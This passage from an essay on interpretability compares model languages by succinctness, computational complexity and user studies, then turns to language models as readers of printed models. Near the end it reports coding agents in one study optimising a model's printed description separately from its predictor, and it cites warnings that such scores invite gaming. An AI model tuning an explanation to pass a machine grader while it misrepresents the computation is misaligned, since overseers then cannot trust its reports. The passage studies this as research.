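where the bars stand for size. The definition only requires that a small enough β exists, even if finding it would take a very long time.

Succinctness is a coarse measure because it ignores polynomial differences in size. For "at least k of 2k − 1" rules, the formula has 2k − 1 weights and the diagram has k² tests. That difference doesn't count, although a reader would surely notice the step from 9 to 25 when k = 5. The number of conditions in the DNF grows faster than any polynomial in k, so DNFs are not at least as succinct as diagrams. Darwiche and Marquis show that some short DNFs have only enormous diagrams, so diagrams are not at least as succinct as DNFs either.

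Trees and DNFs can be ranked by compactness. Any tree can become a DNF with one condition for each path to a "brake" leaf, so the DNF is never much longer. But a tree can be much longer than the equivalent DNF. Suppose a car uses 25 signs in five groups of five and brakes when every sign in at least one group is present. The DNF has five conditions, one for each group. The car carries on when at least one sign is absent from each group. There are 5⁵ = 3,125 situations with exactly one sign absent from each group, and by the earlier argument each needs its own leaf in the tree.

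### Which questions a computer can answer quickly

Darwiche and Marquis compare languages by the size of their models and by which questions a computer can answer quickly about every model in the language. "Quickly" means in time bounded by a polynomial in the model's size. They advise engineers to list the questions they need answered, then choose the most succinct language that allows quick answers to all of them.

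Adding up the situations covered by each condition in the nine-sign DNF doesn't give the number of situations in which the car brakes, because the conditions overlap. Each of the 126 conditions holds in 16 situations, since the other four signs can take any values, so the total is 2,016, but there are only 512 situations. No known method corrects for such overlaps quickly in every DNF. With a diagram that tests each input at most once on any path, a computer can start at the bottom and combine the counts from each test's two branches until it reaches the top. For the nine-sign rule, this gives 256.

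A computer can still answer some questions about a DNF quickly. It can check whether the car ever brakes by looking for one condition that doesn't contradict itself. Checking whether the car *always* brakes is hard with a DNF but easy with these diagrams.

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, used the same idea to test common beliefs about interpretability. They call one class of models more interpretable than another for a given question if, under standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP, the question is provably easier to answer for that class. Several of their questions concern *sufficient reasons*, which are sets of input values that fix the output whatever the other inputs are. When all three of the original signs are present, "close and wet" is a sufficient reason to brake, because the car would brake whether or not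 the gap was closing fast.

In the table, "hard" means that no known method is fast on all large cases. The diagrams, which include ordinary decision trees, test each input at most once on any path.

| Question | Diagrams | Linear formulas | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change to the inputs that would change the output? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| Is this set of values a sufficient reason? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
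| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | Hard | Fast | Harder still |
| If these values are fixed, how many situations give "brake"? | Fast | Hard | Hard |

The ranking of diagrams and linear formulas reverses between the last two questions. To find a smallest reason in a linear formula, a computer can rank the inputs by how much they support the decision and fix them in that order until the rest can no longer change the outcome. For example, the version of the braking formula with unequal weights is 3C + 2F + 2W ≥ 4. When all three signs are present, fixing C guarantees a total of only 3, but also fixing F guarantees 5, so "close and closing fast" is a smallest reason.

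A tree has no such ranking. The path to a leaf is always a sufficient reason, but it may include values that aren't needed. If the car ahead is close, the gap is steady and the road is wet, the three-sign tree tests all three signs, although the close car and the wet road are enough. A computer can quickly find a reason with no unnecessary values by removing them one at a time and checking after each removal that the rest still fix the output. A different set of inputs might give a shorter reason, and finding the shortest is hard even for trees, as *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) also notes in reviewing these results.

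Counting is hard for linear formulas with long, unequal weights because such a formula can have as many different totals as there are situations. Barceló and colleagues prove that counting is easy when the weights are small whole numbers. The nine-sign formula, for example, has only ten possible totals, and the number of situations with a total of at least 5 is 126 + 84 + 36 + 9 + 1 = 256. Counts for formulas with longer weights are easy to approximate, so linear formulas are at a disadvantage only when the weights are long and the count must be exact.

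Neural networks are the hardest class, or tied for hardest, on every question in the table, which fits the common belief that they are hard to interpret. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their measure is the definitive notion of interpretability, and they acknowledge that the ranking depends on the questions they chose. The ranking also reflects the worst case for each class, so a particular network may be much easier to analyse.

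The number of models in an ensemble also affects how hard it is to explain. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) finds that when this number is fixed, most explanation questions are easier to answer for ensembles of trees than for ensembles of linear models. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is again an exception and stays hard for trees.

### Nine questions and seven kinds of model

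The strongest formal result in favour of trees comes from *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021). It covers nine questions that a user or an auditor might ask, such as whether an input is irrelevant to a decision, or whether a higher income could ever cause an applicant to be refused a loan. There are fast methods for answering all nine for decision trees, but, unless P = NP, there are none for any of the nine for DNFs, decision lists, two kinds of tree ensemble or two kinds of neural network. Audemard and colleagues write that this gives "some formal ground" to the intuition that trees are interpretable and other classifiers are not.

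This result is compatible with that of Barceló and colleagues, even though one of the nine questions is about "minimum-cardinality explanations", because these differ from smallest sufficient reasons. A minimum-cardinality explanation is a whole situation that has the same output as the original and as few signs present as possible, and is reached only by removing signs. If four of nine signs are present and the car carries on, the minimum-cardinality explanation is the situation with no signs, while the smallest sufficient reason is the absence of five particular signs. Audemard and colleagues also did not include single linear formulas, so their study doesn't affect the comparison between those formulas and trees.

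Their result is also awkward for the class-based view because decision lists and DNFs score zero out of nine, the same as neural networks. Decision lists are very close to the short rule lists that Rudin recommends, and Audemard and colleagues describe DNFs as arguably the simplest way to write such classifiers in intuitive terms. Anyone who accepts this score as a measure of interpretability has to reject rule lists as uninterpretable along with networks. A computer could answer any of these questions about Rudin's three-rule list almost instantly, but it could do the same for a small enough network.

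"Fast" also means fast relative to the size of the model. For the nineteen-sign rule, a method that takes one step per leaf needs 184,756 steps, because translating the rule into a tree produces that many leaves. Part of the difficulty has moved from answering the question to writing the model down. This problem doesn't arise for a policy that has a small tree, so the advantage of trees is real in that case.

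### How long the reasons have to be

Size and speed depend on the language, but the length of a sufficient reason does not, because the definition of a sufficient reason refers only to inputs and outputs. Equivalent models therefore have the same sufficient reasons, even if one of them is a neural network.

In *Interpretable DNFs*, Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel (2025) define a policy as interpretable for a number k if every decision, whichever way it goes, has a sufficient reason with at most k inputs. They prove that a policy meets this definition exactly when it and its opposite can both be written as DNFs whose conditions have at most k inputs each. The definition limits the length of reasons for both outcomes, whereas in Rudin's loan example a refusal had a short reason but an approval didn't.

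The table applies this to the policies above.

| Policy | Smallest linear formula | Depth of the shallowest tree | Longest reason needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of three signs | 3 weights | 3 | 2 |
| Motorway rule | None | 2 | 2 |
| Five of nine signs | 9 weights | 9 | 5 |
| Ten of nineteen signs | 19 weights | 19 | 10 |

A rule with a short linear formula can thus need long reasons for its decisions. Under the nine-sign rule, justifying braking takes five present signs, and justifying carrying on takes five absent ones. The motorway rule has no linear formula, but two inputs are always enough to explain its decision. Small diagrams don't guarantee short reasons either. The rule about odd numbers has a diagram with 17 tests, but a sufficient reason must include all nine inputs because changing any one of them reverses the output.

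*Additive Models Explained* (2025) notes that researchers commonly assume shorter reasons are more useful. Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, draw on the same psychological finding as Rudin and suggest that more than nine features are probably too many. The nine-sign rule is within that limit, but the nineteen-sign rule is not, because its reasons each contain ten signs. Yet "at least ten of nineteen signs" is as easy to grasp as "at least five of nine", so the length of a reason measures how hard it is to justify one decision, not how hard it is to understand the policy.

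The definition of a sufficient reason is also very strict. Subercaseaux and colleagues describe a linear formula with a threshold of 1,250 and 1,000 inputs, one with a weight of 1,000 and the others with a weight of 1 each. When every input is 1, the shortest sufficient reason has 251 inputs, made up of the heavy one and any 250 others. Yet fixing only the heavy input and setting the rest at random leaves the output unchanged with a probability of at least 0.999999, so most people would accept that input alone as the explanation.

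### What a shallow tree guarantees

This work supports the class-based view with a guarantee about the size of reasons. Every path in a tree is a sufficient reason, so a tree of depth k never needs a reason with more than k inputs, and anyone can check the depth without consulting a reader. Cooper and colleagues point out that trees with a small fixed depth are the only commonly used models with such a guarantee. For linear formulas, decision lists, random forests and neural networks, the size of the reasons can grow in proportion to the number of inputs.

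Shallow trees guarantee short reasons, and so do *nested k-DNFs*, a restricted kind of DNF introduced by Cooper and colleagues. Nested k-DNFs guarantee reasons of at most k inputs, and some have no equivalent tree of depth k. For example, the rule "(a and b) or (c and d)" always has a reason with two inputs but needs a tree of depth 4. On COMPAS data with k = 3, trees and nested DNFs both averaged 65.9% accuracy. The trees had 8 leaves and the DNFs averaged 2.6 conditions, although leaves cover both outcomes and conditions only one. On a banknote dataset with k = 6, however, trees reached 99% accuracy and nested DNFs 90%.

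Every decision made by a tree of depth 3 has a reason with at most three inputs, and this remains true if someone rewrites the tree exactly as a neural network. Those reasons may be much harder to find from the network, which matters to an auditor who has only the network, but not to an applicant who receives a correct reason that someone else has already computed.

The length of a reason also depends on what counts as an input. If the car's software supplied the number of signs present as a single input, that number alone would be a sufficient reason for every decision under the nine-sign rule. Like a program's length in a common language, the length of a reason is stable only after someone has chosen the basic units.

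All these results concern what a computer can do with a model. Darwiche and Marquis distinguish languages that people can read and write with some ease from languages meant for computation, and they observe that the most powerful languages for computation are unsuitable for people to interpret directly. They did not test this on readers, but Booth and colleagues later did, with several of the same logical languages.

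## Whether length explains the differences between forms

Length might be a simpler explanation for much of the evidence so far. Translating a model into another language can make it far longer, and people find long models hard to use. If translation affects readers in no other way, a size limit would be enough and there would be no need to discuss languages. The claim that only length matters implies that longer models are harder to use, which few people doubt. It also implies that two equivalent models of the same length are equally hard to use, which is much less obvious.

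### Equivalent formulas in three domains

Booth, Muise and Shah (2019), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map*, tested people on several of the logical languages that Darwiche and Marquis had compared for use by computers. They wrote programs that drive on a highway, sort casualties by urgency or play chopsticks, a hand game in which players add up fingers. They then used records of each program's behaviour to summarise when it takes a certain action. For example, the car merges left when there is no vehicle to its left and there is one in front of it or to its right. They first wrote each summary as a DNF, then rewrote it in other logical forms.

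The researchers presented every form in English as an indented list, so the forms had the same general layout but differed in logical structure. Participants saw a situation and a summary of a program, then decided whether the program would take a given action. Each domain also included a badly designed program, such as one that makes a car merge left when another vehicle is in the way, so participants could not rely on common sense.

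Twenty-five people recruited at MIT each answered 60 questions in about an hour. Forty-eight of the questions concerned the sensible programs (three domains, eight forms and two situations) and 12 concerned the bad ones. On average, they got 92.6% of the answers right, took 32.5 seconds per question and rated their confidence at 4.56 out of 5.

Booth and colleagues estimated the effects of domain, formula size, and properties that distinguish the languages, rather than an effect for each language. The table gives p-values for the significant effects and a dash for the others.

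| Factor | Forms that have it | Accuracy | Time | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | All | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Formula size | All | – | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| "And" conditions joined by "or" | DNF | – | – | – |
| "Or" conditions joined by "and" | Conjunctive normal form | – | – | – |
| Alternatives that never hold together | Decision diagrams, some DNFs and nested formulas | – | – | – |
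| Parts joined by "and" that share no inputs | Decision diagrams, some nested formulas | – | – | 0.040 (higher) |
| Every "or" splits on one input | Decision diagrams | – | 0.025 (slower) | – |
| Negated groups, such as "none of" | Formulas rewritten to include them | 0.046 (lower) | – | – |

The defining property of DNF had no detectable effect on any of the three measures. Booth and colleagues had expected people to do best with DNF, which researchers often assume is interpretable.

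The analysis treated size as a separate factor, so the last six rows estimate the effect of logical structure with size held constant. Six properties and three measures make 18 tests, so about one would be significant at the 5% level by chance. Three were significant, none of them strongly. This is the best support for the idea that length is what matters. But so many answers were correct that accuracy had little room to vary, and even size had no detectable effect on it (p = 0.946).

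The main study also left out two languages because people in the pilot studies were unwilling to engage with their long formulas. One of these languages requires listing every situation in which the program acts, which would take 256 entries for the nine-sign braking rule.

A size limit can't account for the effect of domain, which was significant on all three measures. A condition counts as one item in a formula whether it concerns a car on the left or a pulse that is not between 40 and 70. In interviews, 17 of the 25 participants called chopsticks the hardest domain, and some blamed the arithmetic.

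Length can't account for the difficulty of negation either. When asked which connectives were hard, 23 participants named "none of", and some said it made them "flip the logic". Yet "none of A, B and C" is shorter than "not A, not B and not C", so replacing the difficult phrase makes a formula longer.

### Lines, concepts and steps

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) separately varied several kinds of complexity in decision sets, which are lists of rules that each link some conditions to an output. The rules described which foods or medicines suited an imaginary alien, so participants had no relevant prior knowledge. Participants chose a suitable recommendation, checked a supplied one, or said whether changing one observation would affect whether a recommendation was right. The researchers recruited 900 people online and analysed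 data from 367, mainly because many of the others had failed the practice questions.

The table shows how much each change added to the time people took to answer correctly. A *new concept* here is a group of conditions, such as "windy or snowing", that recurs in the rules.

| Change to the decision set | Extra seconds, foods | Extra seconds, medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 | 1.2 |
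| One more term in each output | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Writing concepts out in place instead of naming them | −7.9 | −13.0 |
| One more repetition of each condition | 0.9 | 1.9 |

Going from one new concept to five added about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added about nine. Repetition had no statistically significant effect. The study's design may explain part of the gap between concepts and lines, since participants needed every concept to reach the answer but could skip lines whose conditions did not apply.

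The researchers expected naming a combination of conditions to make people faster. In terms of the braking example, people would be faster with "H means the gap is closing fast or the road is wet; brake when C and H" than with "brake when C and (F or W)". They were slower with the named version, even though naming avoids repeating the same conditions in later rules. The names were new to them, so they probably had little chance to benefit from learning them, unlike a programmer who already knows what `sum` does.

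This result also makes it unclear what a size limit should count. Naming a concept adds a line but removes repeated text, so a limit on lines would favour the faster version, and a limit on repetition the slower one.

No kind of complexity significantly affected accuracy, probably because Lage and colleagues had told people to put accuracy before speed. But people made more mistakes when they had to reason about a changed observation, and those questions took 9–21 seconds longer than choosing a recommendation. In most of the experiments, eight extra lines added less time than that.

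In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) distinguished the size of a tree from the part needed to answer a question. They defined *question depth* as the depth of the deepest leaf that someone needs to find the answer. They surveyed 69 researchers, university staff and students, using 98 questions, mostly about trees with 3–11 leaves that classify animals.

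When respondents classified an animal, greater question depth significantly increased their response time in 13 of 18 comparisons and their reported difficulty in 16. The number of leaves had a weaker effect, and only when the question was not trivial. The number of leaves mattered more when respondents had to discover an unusual property within a class, such as a bird that doesn't fly, because they had to scan the whole tree. They got 73% of those questions right, compared with 98% of the classification questions.

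These results fit Lipton's distinction between the size of a model and the work needed to compute one output. A limit of 50 leaves would rule out the nine-sign braking tree for every purpose, although someone who only wants to check individual decisions could use it comfortably.

Respondents also rated how easy 11 whole trees were to understand. The average ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves, 0.88 with the number of nodes and 0.57 with depth. The number of leaves accounts for about 94% of the variation in average ratings (0.97²), while depth accounts for about a third. Within one language and one display, length can explain nearly all the differences in rated difficulty, at least for small trees and if researchers measure length by the number of leaves.

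In other comparisons, Piltaver and colleagues kept the tree the same and changed its presentation. On a scale from −3 to 3, respondents favoured a drawn tree over a plain-text version by 2.31 points on average, while they favoured a tree with four leaves over one with ten by 1.92 points. They favoured meaningful names over meaningless ones by 1.54 points, although the tree's structure was the same. Each figure reflects opinions about a single pair of trees, and respondents had used the drawn style throughout the survey, which probably raised its rating. Even so, presentation can matter as much to people as several extra leaves.

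In this study too, respondents were slower and less accurate when they checked negated statements against a tree. Negation had a larger effect than question depth or the number of leaves.

### The cost of different operations

Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, estimated how much different parts of a formula add to its difficulty. They generated 1,000 random formulas and collected 334 survey responses, each with eight questions. Half of the questions asked for a formula's output or graph. The other half asked how it behaves as one variable changes, for example whether it stays within bounds. Virgolin and colleagues multiplied the share of correct answers by people's average confidence, then fitted this model to the results:

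readability (%) = 79.1 − 0.2 × size − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × nestings

Size is the number of variables, constants and operations. Non-arithmetic operations include sines and square roots, and a nesting is one such operation applied directly to the result of another.

An extra addition sign therefore costs 0.7 points, and an extra cosine costs at least 4.1. The expression sin(cos(x)) has three symbols, two operations (both non-arithmetic) and one nesting, so its readability is

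79.1 − 0.6 − 1.0 − 6.8 − 4.5 = 66.2

A sum of 15 variables has 29 symbols, including 14 addition signs, which gives

79.1 − 5.8 − 7.0 = 66.3

According to the model, a formula with three symbols can be as hard to read as one with 29. The exact figures are not very reliable, because Virgolin and colleagues had only 73 data points after merging similar formulas and the model explains only about half of the variation. They also combined both kinds of question into one score, which could hide differences between tasks like those Piltaver and colleagues found. But the gap between arithmetic and other operations is large, and a plain count of symbols doesn't capture it.

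### Why people may prefer longer rules

Some evidence seems to conflict even with the claim that longer models are harder to understand. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) reports 2,958 judgments from 390 people in five online experiments, two of which examined length. Participants saw a short rule and a longer one that applied to about as many cases, and said which was more plausible. The rules concerned poisonous mushrooms, traffic accidents, the quality of life in cities and film ratings. People had no strong preference for short rules, and in two of the four domains they slightly preferred longer ones. In the other two, as Fürnkranz (2024) summarised, preference was not correlated with length.

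In the mushroom data, one short rule classifies a mushroom as poisonous if it smells foul, which correctly covers 2,160 examples. A longer rule covers 2,192 with five conditions: a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises, a single ring and a silky stalk. Fürnkranz and colleagues find longer rules like this intuitively more convincing, because short ones often rely on a single criterion. Similarly, they note that a trunk is enough to recognise an elephant, but a list that adds tusks, big ears and thick grey skin gives a better idea of what elephants are like.

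Fürnkranz and colleagues call one model more *comprehensible* than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, and more *plausible* if people are more likely to accept it. A rule can have either property without the other. The rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones is easy to apply but implausible. Someone may accept the five-condition mushroom rule because it sounds expert, but then apply it wrongly by misjudging the gills.

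The participants compared rules but never applied them, so their judgments do not show that longer rules are easier to use. How readily people accept a rule can differ from how well they use it, as ratings and predictions did in the highway study. Fürnkranz and colleagues relate their result to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed description more probable than a broader one that includes it. If that is the cause, adding detail could make people trust a rule more without giving them a better reason to.

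The paired rules also covered similar numbers of cases but not always the same ones, so people may have preferred the longer rule for its content rather than its length.

### A complexity formula with user profiles

If different features cost readers different amounts, a better measure than length might weight each feature separately and let the weights vary between readers. Sabbatini (2026), in *A Parametric Model of Cognitive Complexity for Symbolic Knowledge-Based Decision Systems*, proposes a formula of this kind:

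effort = (number of rules)^a × (average cost per rule) × (order factor)^b

cost per rule = (structural cost)^c × (branching factor)^d

The structural cost depends on the variables and constants in a rule, and the branching factor is the number of alternative ways to satisfy it. The order factor is 1 if people can read the rules in any order. If they must read s rules in sequence, it is (s + 1)/2, because to understand a later rule they must know that the earlier ones did not apply. The exponents represent how well the reader tolerates each feature. An exponent of 1 is neutral, and Sabbatini uses 1.3 for a feature that bothers the reader and 0.7 for one that the reader tolerates.

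Sabbatini applied the formula to rules that classify iris flowers by petal size. The table shows the effort for three equivalent versions of the rules and three reader profiles.

| Version | Neutral reader | Domain user | Domain expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three ordered rules, one with "or" | 16.0 | 14.2 | 18.1 |
| Five ordered rules from a decision tree | 24.0 | 13.1 | 43.9 |
| Three unordered rules with "at least m of n" conditions | 20.0 | 26.9 | 15.3 |

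Under the formula, a different version is easiest for each reader, as the relational view would predict. However, no people took part. Sabbatini chose the reader profiles, so the reversals follow from the assumption that non-experts dislike complicated rules and experts dislike long lists. The formula makes the relational view precise enough to test but is not yet evidence for it.

It also gives a doubtful result for the nine-sign braking rule. The phrase "at least five of nine signs" has a branching factor of 126, one for each set of five signs. Its structural cost is 10, since each of the five signs counts as one variable and one constant. For a neutral reader the rule scores 126 × 10 = 1,260, the same as the full DNF, though readers who can count the signs would surely find the phrase easier. Written as a weighted sum, the rule scores only 9² + 1 = 82, so the result depends heavily on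 the notation chosen as basic.

### Separating length from language

Within a single language, length explains a lot. It predicts how difficult people rate a small tree and how long they take to evaluate a formula, and extreme length can make people give up. Booth and colleagues found little difference between languages beyond what size explained, but people nearly always answered the study's questions correctly.

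Other factors also affect how hard a model of a given length is to understand, including negation, unfamiliar concepts, the kind of operation, the meaning of the conditions and the number of steps needed to answer a question. A defender of size limits could add a penalty for each factor. But the choice of language partly determines which of these factors a model contains. For example, a linear formula with unequal weights requires arithmetic that a DNF doesn't. A limit with the right penalties would therefore have to account for language.

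Two direct comparisons suggest that form matters, but they don't fully separate its effect from that of length. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Threshold Operators* (Righetti, Porello and Confalonieri, 2022) compared DNFs with threshold expressions, which work like the linear braking formula. People were generally faster with the threshold expressions, and those less familiar with logic found them more understandable. But a threshold expression can be much shorter than its DNF, so length could explain some of the difference in speed. The type of task and people's backgrounds also affected the results.

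In *What do we even know about interpretability?*, Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman showed people the same model as either a DNF or a score. People relied more on the score but made more serious errors with it. When the score's coefficients were not whole numbers, people behaved much as they did with the DNF. Changing the coefficients does not add any terms, so a limit on the number of terms would not capture this effect. However, the experiment measured reliance and the quality of decisions, not whether people could work out the model's output.

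Researchers could separate the two explanations by varying length and language independently. The table does this for the policy of braking when at least two of three signs are present. Length is again the count of letters, numbers and operators, excluding brackets.

| Language | 9 symbols | 11 symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2C + 2F + W ≥ 3 | 2C + 2F + W − 3 ≥ 0 |
| "And" and "or" | (C and (F or W)) or (F and W) | (C and F) or (C and W) or (F and W) |

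All four expressions give the same action in all eight situations. If only length matters, people should do equally well with the two expressions in each column and slightly worse with those on the right. If language matters too, they should do better with one expression in a column than with the other.

A real experiment would need many policies, most of them larger than this one, so that people make enough mistakes to reveal a difference. It would also need a plain layout for every form, questions in both directions, and readers with and without programming experience. The researchers should also record how many steps each question takes, since two expressions with the same number of symbols can require different numbers of steps. If the better expression in a column changed with the question or the reader, no single size limit could replace the choice of language.

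## Language models as translators and readers of models

An experiment with many policies, several languages and more than one kind of reader would require hundreds of people, some of them programmers, to answer tedious questions for hours. Language models, which are neural networks trained to read and write text, can answer the same questions cheaply and as often as needed, so several groups have started using them in place of human readers.

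Kohler and colleagues, who measured models without any reader, give another reason to look for a substitute for user studies, since each study concerns only particular users and a particular application. A language model is a compromise, because some texts are harder for it than others, as they are for a person, but anyone can run it again on the same text. *ConSim* (2025) uses language models to test explanations of text classifiers, and presents these tests as approximations that can motivate later studies with people, not as replacements for them. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (2024) reran one human study of explanations with language models and reproduced most of its conclusions, although the results varied with the model used.

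### Explaining a program and building it again

If a program is easy to understand, someone should be able to explain it in ordinary words, and a second person should be able to write a program that behaves the same way from that explanation alone. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, turned this idea into a score. They gave every role to copies of GPT-4, then a leading language model:

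1. An *explainer* reads the program and a description of its programming language, and explains the program in English.
2. A *verifier* checks the explanation for programming jargon and keywords of the language. If it finds any, the explainer writes a new one.
3. A *reconstructor* reads the explanation and the description of the language, but not the program, and writes a new program.
4. A behaviour measure B compares the two programs, usually on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical behaviour).

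The score for a set Π of n programs is the average result:

LINT(Π, B) = (1/n) × Σ B(π, R(E(π, G, C), G))

The sum runs over the programs π in the set. E is the explainer, R the reconstructor, G the description of the language and C a list of constraints on the explanation.

The explainer must give a high-level account without jargon and without going through the code line by line, though it may include numbers. Without these constraints, it could dictate a neural network weight by weight, and the reconstructor would rebuild the network perfectly. The network would then get a perfect score although nobody understood it any better. The verifier enforces the constraints only partly, because it looks for jargon and keywords, so a line-by-line account in everyday words could still pass.

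The score also overstates how reliably an explanation leads to a correct program, because the reconstructor writes five programs from each explanation and Bashir and colleagues keep the best one. If a vague explanation gave a correct program only 30% of the time, at least one of five independent attempts would be correct about 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵).

The first test compared ten ordinary C programs for tasks such as sorting with winning entries for the same tasks from a contest for unreadable code. On the new measure, the ordinary programs all scored 1 and the contest entries all scored 0. This is reassuring, but the two groups are easy to tell apart without the measure.

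Bashir and colleagues' main experiment used policies for MicroRTS, a strategy game in which two players collect resources, put up buildings and train units to fight each other. A search algorithm had written 20 of the policies in a small language made for the game, and people had written another ten in Java. The researchers then added useless code to each policy, 10 or 23 lines for those written by the algorithm and 38 or 71 for those written by people. One snippet, for example, orders units to harvest only if they are builders, but only builders can harvest.

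| Policies | Measure | Original | Some useless code | More useless code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by an algorithm | Same action | 0.945 | 0.866 | 0.732 |
| Written by an algorithm | Same match result | 0.840 | 0.705 | 0.490 |
| Written by people | Same action | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Written by people | Same match result | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

"Same action" measures fidelity in the situations that the original policy met in matches against ten opponents. The fall to 0.732 is worse than it sounds because even quite different policies often agree. Many actions in a match consist of workers collecting resources, whatever the player's strategy. When Bashir and colleagues replaced a policy with another picked at random from the same 20, the two chose the same action 73.3% of the time. With 23 useless lines, the explanation therefore led to a program that was no closer to the original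 than a random alternative, and its match results were worse than the random alternative's score of 0.615.

### A score for the text

The experiment with useless code shows that a LINT score is a property of a program's text, as read by a particular language model with a particular description of the language, rather than of the policy. Suppose two programs choose the same action in every situation. B depends only on behaviour, so it gives the same value whichever of the two we compare with a given rebuilt program. If their LINT scores still differ by more than chance, the explanations must have differed, and the only thing that changed for the explainer was the program's text.

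This is good evidence that the way a policy is written affects a machine reader, but it covers only a narrow kind of rewriting. The useless lines made the programs longer without changing their language, so a defender of size limits could accept all these results. The Java policies' better scores don't show an effect of language either, because those policies also behaved differently from the others. Bashir and colleagues also warn that a language unlike those in the model's training data can make a clear program look obscure.

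Models newer than GPT-4 still have this weakness. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) reports a test in which language models predicted the output of Java programs before and after four kinds of change: renamed variables, dead code, scrambled control flow, and extra layers of function calls. The researchers kept a changed program only if it still behaved like the original on the benchmark's tests. The combined results for the four changes showed worse predictions on both collections of programs. Renaming a variable barely affects a program's structure, so separate results for each change would give better evidence of whether length is responsible.

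### What the explanation left out

A high score doesn't mean that the prose contained everything in the program. In one of the MicroRTS policies, an inner loop gives the order to train workers before any other order goes out:

```
Original                      Rebuilt from the explanation
for each unit:                for each unit:
    for each unit:                train a worker
        train a worker            other orders
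    other orders
```

Only a base can train workers. In the original, the inner loop goes through the units until it reaches the base, so the player's resources go to training workers first. In the rebuilt program, a unit listed before the base could spend those resources on something else first.

According to the explanation, every unit should train two workers if possible. It omitted that this came first, and the reconstructor dropped the inner loop. Yet the two programs behaved identically on all of Bashir and colleagues' measures. At the start of a match, when the player trains workers, nothing else can use up the resources, because the player has no barracks in which to train fighters and doesn't yet have the resources to build one.

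The priority rule was therefore in the code but not in the prose, and the score didn't reflect the omission. On a map where the player starts with a barracks, the two programs could well behave differently. As with the braking rule learned in the desert, a missing condition went unnoticed because no test depended on it. This omission is easy to make in prose because an English list of orders doesn't make clear whether the sequence matters, while a loop has to specify whether it does.

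### Two hundred questions about a printed model

Bashir and colleagues advise against using LINT as a target. A system optimised for it might learn to ignore the constraints and produce explanations that only another machine could use. In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) did use a score from a machine reader as a target, and their results show both the benefits and the dangers.

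Singh and colleagues wanted to help AI agents that analyse data. Most tools for interpreting data produce charts and tables for people, so the researchers looked for models whose printed form suits a language model. These models predict a number from a table of inputs. Each model's score is the share of questions that GPT-4o, a successor of GPT-4, answers correctly when it sees only the text printed to describe the fitted model.

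There are 200 questions in six groups, on which inputs matter, what the model predicts for a given case, how a prediction responds to a change, which input would produce a given output, how the model is structured, and how it behaves on more complicated functions. In a typical test, the researchers generate data from 3x₀ + 2x₁ plus noise, with x₂ irrelevant, and fit a linear model, which prints

y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01

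GPT-4o then has to compute the model's prediction when x₀ is 2 and the other inputs are 0. The answer is 2.98 × 2 + 0.01 = 5.97.

In the example that Singh and colleagues illustrate, GPT-4o answered three questions correctly but failed to find the input for a stated output. To find it, the reader has to solve the equation. Singh and colleagues suggest that a decision tree would make this easier, since its possible outputs are already written at its leaves. Among the questions used during development, the pass rate over all models was 90% for a simple prediction (a forward question) and 25% for the reverse (a backward question). But on the questions held back for the final evaluation, it was 29% for predictions on small linear problems and 64% for reverse questions on linear data. The direction of a question evidently doesn't by itself determine how hard it is for a language model.

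The table shows how some of the models did on the 157 held-back questions. Prediction rank is a model's average position among 483 models at predicting new cases in 65 datasets, from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

| Model | Questions passed | Prediction rank |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 69% | 0.60–0.82 |
| Tree with at most eight leaves | 66% | 0.60–0.82 |
| TabPFN, a large pretrained neural network | 17% | 0.16 |
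| HingeEBM, found by the search described below | 71% | 0.19 |
| SmartAdditive, found by the same search | 73% | 0.62 |

The difference between linear regression and the small tree is about five questions. The researchers also fitted each model separately, so the result doesn't compare two notations for one model. Many of the questions use data from linear functions, which suit linear regression better than a tree.

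TabPFN scored low for a different reason. Its printout doesn't contain the information needed to work out a prediction. When Singh and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.4, TabPFN's score fell to about zero. They report that such drops often occurred because GPT-5.4 declined to answer when information was missing, whereas GPT-4o guessed and was sometimes right. The 17% is therefore a fair score for TabPFN's printout, but it doesn't show how well a language model would do with a network whose weights were all written out.

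*VERBA* (2025) comes closer to that comparison. It had language models describe in prose how two models differ in behaviour, with and without access to the models' internals. The internals were printed rules for decision trees and weights for neural networks. Access to them improved the descriptions in every case, but the language models made better use of a tree's rules than of a network's weights or a logistic regression's details. This agrees with the user studies in which people found small trees easier than networks.

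### A readable text for a different computation

Singh and colleagues used coding agents to search for better models. The agent repeatedly changed a short Python program that defines a model and the text it prints, measuring after each change how accurately the model predicted and how many development questions GPT-4o could answer about it. Nine runs produced 467 models. In eight of the ten that the researchers selected for closer study, the agent had optimised the printed text separately from the predictor.

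HingeEBM is the clearest case. Its predictor has two stages:

1. It fits a formula made of straight pieces. A term such as a × max(0, x − t), called a *hinge*, contributes nothing until x reaches t and then rises with slope a.
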